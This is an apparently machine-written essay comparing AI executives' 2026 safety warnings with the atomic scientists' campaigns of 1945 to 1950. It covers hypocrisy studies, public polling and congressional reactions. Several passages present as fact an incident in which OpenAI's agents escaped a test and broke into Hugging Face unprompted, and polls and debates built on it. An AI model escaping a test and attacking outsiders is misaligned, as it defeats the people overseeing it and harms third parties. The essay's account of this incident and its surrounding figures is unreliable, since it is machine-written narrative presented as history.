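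The conclusion follows only if the good that the company does outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the careful company. Its safety research and example reduce that by a fifth, to 8%. But its competition pushes everyone to move faster and leaves less time for precautions, which raises the risk by a quarter, back to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people who estimate them at a laboratory have strong reasons to judge their own work favorably.

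The premise that AI will come anyway does not settle when it will come. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. But by April 2026 its Mythos Preview was ahead of every other model in the British government's test of a simulated network takeover. A company in that position can say only that somebody else would soon have done the work, not that somebody already had. Amodei has written that delaying a new model by six weeks is "very substantial". If so, bringing a dangerous capability forward by six weeks is substantial too.

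*We Must Pace the Frontier* makes three proposals, and Amodei promised to carry out only one of them, admitting outside evaluators, regardless of what anyone else did. He committed to a slower pace only if competitors and governments acted too.

A promise to slow down if competitors do the same is not hypocritical in itself. Suppose an executive most wants every laboratory to slow down, but would rather they all race than slow down alone while less careful competitors take the lead. That executive will keep racing and will sincerely ask for a rule that stops the race. Similarly, people who want higher taxes seldom send the government extra money, and few observers conclude that they are lying about what they want.

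Critics can point out that both companies launched new models that same month. The dates make the objection stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI. AFP reported that OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before Amodei published his essay and Altman agreed with it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, ten days after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. The launch broke no promise in the essay, since Anthropic had never offered to stop releasing models unilaterally. But a strong new model pressures competitors to respond, and Amodei gives that pressure as the reason no company can slow down alone.

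Continuing to build a technology is weak evidence of whether an executive believes their own warning about it, because a sincere executive would keep building for the reasons in Anthropic's constitution and an insincere one would keep building for the money. A company that warns and keeps building therefore hasn't given the kind of costly signal that Kokotajlo gave when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

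### The German bomb and the rival laboratory

The atomic scientists also argued that a worse rival would build the bomb first. The argument was reasonable in 1939, when German scientists had discovered fission and nobody outside Germany could be sure what they would do with it, but it was mistaken. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme had little support from its government and "never came remotely close" to a bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, Rotblat recalls suspecting before he left that his work was not really justified, but carrying on for a time because the Germans might find a shortcut.

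Work on the bomb continued after the reason for it disappeared. PSR Arizona notes that the staff at Los Alamos worked just as hard after Germany surrendered, although nobody thought that Japan could build a bomb before the war ended. This shows that a fear can persuade people to start a project and have little to do with whether they finish it. It does not prove that the staff had lied about Germany, since a project of that size is hard to stop in wartime when it is a few months from success.

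AI companies know far more about their rivals than the American atomic bomb scientists knew about the German project, because the companies can use each other's products and see their progress. But they partly created this rivalry themselves. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they were worried about what Google might do with advanced AI, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements that included safety. Both companies were meant to be more careful than their rivals, but they also became competitors for the others to fear. The American bomb project could not have provoked the German one in this way, because it was secret.

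Rotblat could also say what would make him stop, and he stopped when it happened. A laboratory that builds because its rivals are reckless ought to be able to do the same. The obvious condition is a binding agreement, with inspections, that holds its main rivals to the same limits. If governments offered one and the laboratory resisted it or kept adding new conditions, that would be much better evidence of insincerity than a product launch. Coxon's complaint about paranoia at Anthropic gives reason to worry that the company could keep changing its condition.

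### How people judge hypocrites

Listeners do not usually reason about hypocrisy this way. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which people read about a fictional climate researcher whose personal energy use varied between accounts. Readers found the researcher less credible when the researcher's carbon footprint was large, and were less willing to reduce their own energy use after reading the advice.

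A researcher's electricity use has no effect on how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so it is a mistake to doubt the science because of it. Doubting the researcher's advice makes more sense. If an expert who urges people to use less energy doesn't do so, the advice may be harder to follow than it sounds, or the expert may not think it matters much. The AI laboratories mostly give a different kind of advice, asking for rules that would bind everyone. But a 2019 follow-up by the same three researchers found that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. The effect was much smaller when the speaker had since cut back.

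*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies testing the idea that people dislike hypocrites more for giving a false impression of how they behave than for failing to live up to their principles. In one study, 619 participants read short stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. Condemning something works as a claim not to do it, and it worked better than saying so outright. It also brought harsher judgement on people who were caught. Participants had a lower opinion of someone who downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice than of someone who had simply denied doing it.

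The most useful result for builders is that participants did not harshly judge people who condemned a practice but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, even though the actions of these "honest hypocrites" contradicted their stated values as much as other hypocrites' did. The admission had to correct the false impression that they avoided the practice, so admitting an unrelated fault did not help.

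On this account, an executive who condemns reckless racing in general terms leads listeners to assume that his own company is not racing, and they will resent him when they learn that it is. He would do better to admit that it is racing and explain why. Anthropic's constitution comes close to this when it acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The experiments are an imperfect comparison, because their characters admitted to small personal misdeeds and none was earning billions of dollars from them. The studies also measured what people thought of the speaker, and people can dislike a speaker and still believe the warning, as polls about Elon Musk suggest.

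### Whether the makers should design the remedy

Teller questioned his own standing to speak about the bomb. In his letter to Szilard, published by Atomic Archive as *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he wrote that the "accident" of having worked out such a dreadful weapon should not give him and his colleagues "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and the only cause he felt entitled to take up was ending the secrecy that kept them from exercising it.

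This principle, though attractive, could not work in July 1945 because the public did not know that the bomb existed. If the scientists kept quiet, a few officials and their chosen advisers would decide. Oppenheimer was one of those advisers. Teller recalls that he was inclined to sign Szilard's petition until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions. Years later, Teller learned that shortly before that conversation Oppenheimer had helped persuade a panel of four scientists to recommend using the bomb without prior warning. The panel's report of 16 June made that recommendation while disclaiming any "special competence" in the political and military problems of atomic power.

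Teller wrote this nearly four decades later, after testifying against Oppenheimer, so his account of a private conversation needs caution. He also quotes the note he sent Oppenheimer with a copy of his reply, telling him that he believed the reply agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Since Teller knew his director would read the reply, he may not have given his own opinion in it. Still, the panel's recommendation is on record. The rule that scientists should stay out of politics silenced Szilard's side of the argument and left the other side with direct access to the government.

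Teller did not keep to the rule either. In a 1950 article for the *Bulletin*, he wrote that it was not the scientist's job to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, though he had been lobbying energetically for one. By 1983 he had a more workable position. He thought that scientists' political opinions deserve no special weight, but that scientists have an obligation to speak out when a political decision involves technical matters. He regretted having let Oppenheimer persuade him so easily, and said that at Los Alamos he had failed his "first test".

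Under Teller's later position, Amodei may propose a law for his own industry, as he did in November 2026, but has no special claim to settle its terms. Some parts of the proposal depend on knowledge that builders have, such as what an evaluator would need to see inside a laboratory to notice that a company had skipped a test. But the length of the waiting period, 60 to 90 days, depends on how much risk people will accept in return for earlier medicines, higher profits or a lead over China, and an engineer at Anthropic has no more right to decide that than anyone else who would have to live with the result.

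## What the public believed

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but they had thought so before that year's warnings began, and few trusted the executives who gave them. Fear of AI is therefore a poor measure of whether builders persuaded anyone, because it can also come from a film, a threatened job or a news report about a hacked company. People can also believe a builder's warning without wanting that builder to manage the danger. Pollsters have asked whether people fear AI far more often than whether they believe the warnings or want builders to manage the danger.

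### The bomb in the polls, 1945 to 1948

When the atomic scientists began their campaign, most Americans approved of the bomb. In a Gallup poll taken between 10 and 15 August 1945, 85% approved of using it on Japanese cities. In September, 69% thought developing the bomb was a good thing and 17% thought it was a bad thing. By October 1947 the figures were 55% and 38%. The scientists may have helped to change people's minds, but in those two years Americans had also read John Hersey's account of the survivors of Hiroshima and seen relations with the Soviet Union collapse.

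The scientists' proposal for international control was much less popular than the bomb itself. When Gallup asked in the late summer of 1945 whether the United States should keep the secret of the bomb or put it under the control of the United Nations Security Council, nearly three-quarters wanted to keep it and about one in seven chose the United Nations. The wording put the scientists' proposal at a disadvantage because it implied that there was a secret to keep, while Franck's committee had argued that other countries would soon work out how to build a bomb themselves. The question also didn't mention the inspections those countries would have had to accept in return.

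Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart's *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948) reports the most thorough study, done for a committee of the Social Science Research Council in June and August 1946, before and after the Navy tested atomic bombs on warships at Bikini. Almost everyone had heard of the bomb, and most people thought there was a real danger that somebody would use it against the United States, yet comparatively few said it worried them much. Many expected their country to find a defence.

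Such calm makes sense for someone who expects a defence against the bomb, but the scientists insisted that none was possible. Americans had accepted what Hiroshima proved about the weapon but were slower to accept claims supported only by the scientists' word and arguments.

The well-known polls of these years covered the bomb and its control but did not measure trust in the scientists themselves. The closest measure is the rating Yale history students gave Oppenheimer before Hovland and Weiss's experiment, but students of one subject at one university are a poor guide to national opinion. In its national polls, Gallup then let interviewers choose whom to question as long as they filled quotas for groups such as men and women, a method that contributed to its wrong forecast of the 1948 presidential election. That kind of error probably would not account for a gap as wide as the one on sharing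 the secret, but it could account for a difference of a few points.

### Concern about AI before and after the warnings of 2026

Americans were worried about AI soon after the builders' first collective warning, a one-sentence statement on extinction. Less than two months later, in July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten human existence, and 86% of voters believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree that AI "could" do these things.

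Pollsters have since asked several times whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers from February, before the summer's incidents and resignations. That survey had an unusually large sample of 5,119 adults and a margin of error of 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI Topline*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May. Two more polls followed Coxon's resignation in September. Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online for Reuters (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published theirs in October, and the Los Angeles Times ran the agency's report as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

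| Date | Pollster | Too fast, or should slow down | Too slow, or should not slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute (voters only) | 72% | 8% |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew | 63% | 2% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | 71% | 2% |
| Four days to 20 September 2026 | Ipsos for Reuters | 55% | 13% |
| Published October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% | 8% |

The table shows no sign that the warnings of 2026 made more people want a slower pace, but the questions differ too much to rule it out. The 2023 poll asked people whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up. Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results chose one of the three speeds. Among people with an opinion, Pew's share for "too quickly"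 rises to 75%, which would make the public look calmer in October than in February. More likely, the results differ because unsure people tend to pick the middle answer when they have to choose.

Comparisons are more reliable when one pollster repeats the same question. In September 39% of Ipsos's respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since March. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. A larger change came before the busiest months of warnings. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, so the new pessimism may have been largely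 about work.

The warnings did reach people, as 69% in the Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. This doesn't show that they believed the warnings, and people often overstate how closely they follow the news. A CBS News poll published on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they wanted to slow development but not stop it, a view closer to Amodei's than to that of campaigners who want a halt.

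Even the fear of losing control of AI can come from sources other than its builders. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator* when he talked about machines that kill people.

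Party may now affect the answers more than it did. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought so. President Trump argued against a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, though differences in the pollsters' methods could account for part of the wider gap. If the gap has really widened, Democrats and Republicans will increasingly respond differently to the same warning.

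### Whom people trust about AI

In the autumn of 2025 the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports whom respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Before the questions about advanced AI, respondents read descriptions of it, one of which included critics' warnings of "extreme risks". This could have made their answers more alarmed, but it gave them no obvious reason to trust university researchers more than journalists.

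These results put Bengio, a professor, in the group the public found most credible, but not Amodei or Altman. Coxon is harder to place because the published results combine company executives and engineers, so they can't show whether people would put more trust in an engineer who resigns than in his former chief executive.

Alarm and distrust often went together. Among people who were very concerned about the long-term effects of AI, 30% trusted nobody on its safety, so many people share the belief that builders want to spread but trust nobody who spreads it. People who knew more about AI were not more trusting either. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do, and 26% of those who scored highest trusted nobody. Of the same group, 79% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest.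 The lowest scorers were the ones who trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

The survey also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies developing the technology, which came fourth. Evidently, many people would let builders have some say but few want them in charge.

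In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab, a polling firm that studies young people, asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" A majority distrusted each of the nine executives listed. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir, 79% Peter Thiel, its chairman, 71% Zuckerberg, 70% Musk and 69% Altman. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* adds figures of about 76% for Amodei, 74% for Google's Sundar Pichai, around 70% for Huang and 65% for Nadella, the least distrusted of the nine.

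Amodei had warned about AI more persistently than anyone else on that list, yet respondents trusted him less than Nadella, who had played down the danger. That is the opposite of what we would expect if warning the public earned an executive trust. But the result may have depended more on how well known the two men were than on anything they had said. Respondents who had never heard of Amodei could still say they didn't trust him, and another survey that spring found that most Americans knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. The poll also covered only young adults, and because it was about responsible conduct, it can't show how many of them believed Amodei's warnings.

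### Believing Musk without trusting him

Slingshot Strategies, a polling firm, came closest to separating belief in a warning from trust in the person who gave it. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, it asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions, which they answered aloud into a microphone. In one question, the firm quoted Musk as calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

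Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that the warnings resonated with many respondents but that a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building what he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record put him in a better position than most to manage it. It is consistent to take the danger seriously and still refuse the speaker a role in handling it.

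The evidence has two weaknesses. Slingshot asked only about trust, so its finding that the warnings resonated with people depends on how analysts sorted remarks that respondents happened to make. The survey also asked about an incident in which Musk's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale, which disgusted respondents. If Slingshot asked the questions in the order it lists them, respondents had just been reminded of a failure at Musk's own company when they judged whether he could manage AI. Many had also made up their minds about him long before. The firm found that people's views on Musk owning Grok had less to do with the product than with how they already felt about him.

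Another question gave some indication of how the public views a costly signal. It described how Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and how the government had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Respondents of both parties praised Anthropic, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that the company had been right. But the description was close to the one Anthropic would have given, and the question was about the use of AI in war. Anthropic's chief executive also didn't receive similar praise in the CNBC poll of young adults a few months later.

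A warning can affect people even when they know little about who gave it. Slingshot told respondents that "an AI executive" had said on television that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Of those respondents, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. None were told that the same forecast came from an economist or a union official, so the results don't show whether the warning was more effective because the speaker came from the industry.

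### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

Commentators disagree about whether the warnings are honest or a form of marketing, but none of the main national polls appears to have asked the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) raised the possibility in March that the executives' gloomy talk "could also simply be honest". It quoted Paul Keary, the head of Teneo, a consultancy that advises chief executives, who credited American chief executives with "intellectual honesty".

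The closest evidence comes from a poll taken for CBS News (2026) in May, which asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were pursuing each of four aims by encouraging people to use AI. In the poll, 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power. Slightly fewer said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances (71%) or make tasks easier (68%).

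If 78% thought the companies wanted power and 71% thought they wanted scientific progress, at least 49% must have thought they wanted both. So at least about half the public thinks AI companies have both selfish and worthy aims, whereas commentators tend to argue as if a company must be either sincere or self-interested. These people may well see the companies' warnings the same way, and suspect Anthropic of enjoying the publicity while accepting that its fear is real. The poll doesn't show that they do, because its questions covered why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it.

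The public already distrusted the industry's promises in 2023. In that year's July poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, weeks after many of those executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. A voter could believe the statement and still not trust the executives to regulate AI. In September 2026, when the companies were asking for limits, 73% of Ipsos's respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The executives largely agreed with the public about the danger, but this did not persuade people that the companies were dealing with it.

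### Replacing the executives with a break-in

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested how people respond to a message about AI risk when it doesn't mention the executives. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message, and held focus groups to discuss the message. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

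Engagious wanted to find a message that would win support for safety rules. The script began with harms that people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres and damage to children, and used the credibility it had gained there to introduce catastrophe. It finished with six measures:

- federal testing of AI systems for risks;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" in every company for use in a crisis;
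- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for the states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

The argument in the first-round script was that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

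Between the rounds, more details emerged about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious then replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm describes a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants, including conservatives, had dismissed the dangers as guesswork and scaremongering in July, but now the dangers seemed plausible to them.

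This fits the earlier reasoning about testimony, since the break-in is evidence regardless of who mentions it or why. Conservatives who suspected the three men of an agenda had no such reason to discount the event. The break-in also hurt OpenAI's reputation, so the company had little reason to invent it.

The tests are still weak evidence for that explanation. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so nobody outside the firm can tell how large a "sizable" effect was. The firm also did not randomly assign participants to scripts. People in July heard one version, and people in August heard the other after three more weeks of news about AI.

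The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The old argument had failed because users didn't think AI was making them stupid. The new version included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming titles such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. That admission alone may have won some people over, since admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched can disarm a sceptic.

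Engagious also did not show that the executives put anyone off. It replaced a weak argument with a vivid story, which might have beaten a warning from Hinton or a panel of university researchers just as easily. Hovland and Weiss had avoided this problem by changing only the name of the source. A better test of the AI message would randomly assign several thousand people to four scripts featuring the executives, the break-in, both or neither. If the script with both were less persuasive than the break-in alone, the executives would be weakening the message. If it were more persuasive, their warnings would be more convincing because an event had borne them out, as happened with the atomic scientists' warnings in 1945.

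Conservatives in the second round accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. Engagious also tested a script with promises of great gains from AI in health, food and wealth, and participants did not believe many of them. The distrust that weakened the executives' warnings seems to extend to the industry's promises.

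### Hiroshima and Hugging Face

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the President, the newspapers and soon photographs confirmed the bomb's power to the public more convincingly than any petition from the atomic scientists could have. The scientists could then spend their time arguing about what would follow.

The break-in at Hugging Face has done much less for the AI researchers' credibility, partly because few people noticed it. Almost every American had heard of the atomic bomb within a year of Hiroshima, but weeks after the break-in became news, most of Engagious's participants had not heard of it. It killed nobody and left nothing to photograph. The public could learn what the agents had done only from the companies involved and a few outside investigators who had seen the records.

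The atomic scientists were also warning of more attacks like Hiroshima, whereas a break-in is far less severe than the extinction that some AI researchers fear. The break-in shows that agents can get out of a test and attack outsiders without being told to, which many people had thought fanciful. It is little evidence of whether a far more capable system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Participants who heard about the break-in and then considered extinction in the same evening may have overestimated how strongly the first supports the warning about the second.

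In one respect, the AI researchers have an easier task than the atomic scientists did. Americans first knew the atomic bomb as the weapon that had ended the war, so they were grateful for it and reluctant to share it. The explosion that proved the scientists right about the bomb's power also made it harder to win support for their remedy. Nobody associates the break-in with a victory, and people in the focus groups supported new rules before they had accepted that a catastrophe was likely.

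Events sometimes make a warning less convincing. Many reporters who watched the tests at Bikini in July 1946 expected the bomb to annihilate the fleet, and were disappointed when most of the ships stayed afloat after the first explosion. The bomb was as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, but it looked smaller against the ocean. Similarly, if a laboratory catches its next runaway agents within minutes, people may conclude the danger is under control, even if those agents were more capable than the ones that got into Hugging Face.

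## What governments did with the warnings

Officials who hear a builder's warning may act on it, accept it but reject the proposed remedy, or use it to justify a decision they had already made. The builder's authority changed the decision only if officials would have chosen differently without it. Nobody can test this directly, but it helps to know what officials wanted beforehand and whether other builders were telling them the opposite.

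### Using the bomb on Japan

The Chicago scientists wanted a demonstration before any attack on a city, and Szilard also tried to reach politicians in person. On 28 May 1945 he, Urey and Walter Bartky, a colleague from the Metallurgical Laboratory, visited James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard feared that using the bomb would start an arms race. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that showing the bomb's power would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in making policy had made a bad impression on him, an objection to Szilard's standing that didn't address his forecast.

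Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June, before Franck's committee had finished its report, the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Officials then referred the idea of a demonstration to a panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron and ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The panel answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the Interim Committee did not change its recommendation.

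Better access might not have helped the Chicago scientists. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, belonged to the Interim Committee. On 27 June he argued in a memorandum that the United States should warn Japan two or three days before using the bomb, but the plan did not change.

Opinion in Chicago was also less clear than Szilard's petition suggests. In July the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on five options. The most popular, chosen by 46%, was to give a military demonstration in Japan and then offer a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Compton later presented the poll as support for using the bomb, but scientists who chose that option could have meant something much less deadly than destroying a city.

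The historian Barton Bernstein argues that American leaders had long assumed they would use the bomb and never seriously looked for a way to avoid it. If he is right, neither the panel's authority nor Szilard's changed the decision. The panel's authority did let officials reject a demonstration on scientific advice, although no one could determine from physics whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

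### The Atomic Energy Act

The scientists had their clearest success against the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role. In October 1945 the House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings and prepared to advance the bill. Scientists at the project's sites protested, and the committee reopened the hearings for another day, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a younger Chicago physicist, spoke against the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had sent a telegram supporting it, and Oppenheimer testified for it.

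Scientists who were mostly junior helped to defeat a bill that their most famous colleagues had endorsed, so prestige cannot explain the result. They had organised well, opening an office in Washington, explaining nuclear physics to senators, and persuading unions, churches and women's groups to support civilian control.

They also had allies who opposed the bill for their own reasons. James Newman, a lawyer on the White House staff, objected that the bill would make the atomic commission too independent of the President, and Truman withdrew his support. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy and introduced a rival bill in December.

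In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Senators then amended McMahon's bill to give the armed forces a formal committee that would watch over the civilian commission. Truman signed the bill into law as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

The Atlantic credits the scientists with rallying support for the Act, and cites Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), a history of the movement drawn from archives and interviews. Smith puts the scientists' lobbying at the centre of her account. She knew many of them through her husband, who had been a metallurgist at Los Alamos, so her view is well informed but probably sympathetic. The scientists' authority largely explains why Congress stopped to reconsider, since in October 1945 few other people could tell a senator how secrecy would affect research. It explains less about the final law,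 which also depended on alarm about spies and on Truman's wish to control the commission.

### International control

The atomic scientists came closest to writing foreign policy in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led a board of five consultants who did most of the work. Oppenheimer, the board's only physicist, taught the others the science and supplied the main idea.

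The consultants started from the fact that nuclear power requires much of the same material and equipment as bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to work out what its government intended. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Individual countries would do only safer work, such as research with small reactors. This would make inspection much simpler, because any country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

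Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the United Nations' atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

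Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the original version would probably have failed too. Both versions let the United States keep its bombs while the controls took effect in stages, and both required the Soviet Union to let foreigners run mines and plants on its territory. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945 and had little reason to stop while only the Americans had the weapon. The scientists' authority shaped what the United States offered but had no influence in Moscow.

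### The hydrogen bomb and its rival experts

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended the October meeting, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, advised against it, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

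They objected mainly that such a bomb could be made almost unlimited in power, which would make it chiefly a means of killing civilians. Six members wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi considered it evil in itself and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

Edward Teller had been working on the hydrogen bomb since the war, and Lawrence shared his enthusiasm. Early in October, Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez consulted Teller at Los Alamos, then argued for the bomb in Washington to the commission's staff and members of Congress. McMahon, who had championed civilian control three years earlier, strongly supported them. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the weapon.

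Teller and Lawrence could help politicians who favoured the hydrogen bomb without proving Oppenheimer wrong, because their support let those politicians cite physicists as eminent as the ones who opposed it. The dispute was also largely about what would happen if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, and physicists had no special expertise on that question.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes. According to Lilienthal, one of the three, he asked whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. The armed forces and Senator McMahon wanted the bomb, and fear of a Soviet weapon added to the pressure, so Truman might well have made the same decision without Teller and Lawrence.

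The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not campaign publicly, as scientists had in 1945, because their advice was secret. Four days after Truman announced the decision to develop the bomb, Hans Bethe and 11 other physicists asked the government to promise never to use it first. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), Jessica Wang describes deep divisions among scientists over the Cold War and shows how anticommunism stifled their politics. Both help explain why a public campaign like the one in 1945 would have been much harder to mount by 1950.

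The committee's caution had some technical basis. The design Teller favoured in 1949 turned out not to work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam found a practical one only in 1951. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the committee's advice without serious danger. He thought the Americans could have caught up in time even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead.

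### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

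The best evidence that a builder changed what legislators did is a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, who come from both parties, were working on a safety bill motivated largely by Coxon's resignation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays the report. The claim comes from unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, and they could have been exaggerating. Lawmakers were also already worried about cyberattacks by AI agents when Coxon spoke, so his authority cannot be the whole explanation.

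The senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Despite doubting the warning, the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff the time needed to learn about the subject.

On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress at a private meeting convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters that AI was now designing better AI.

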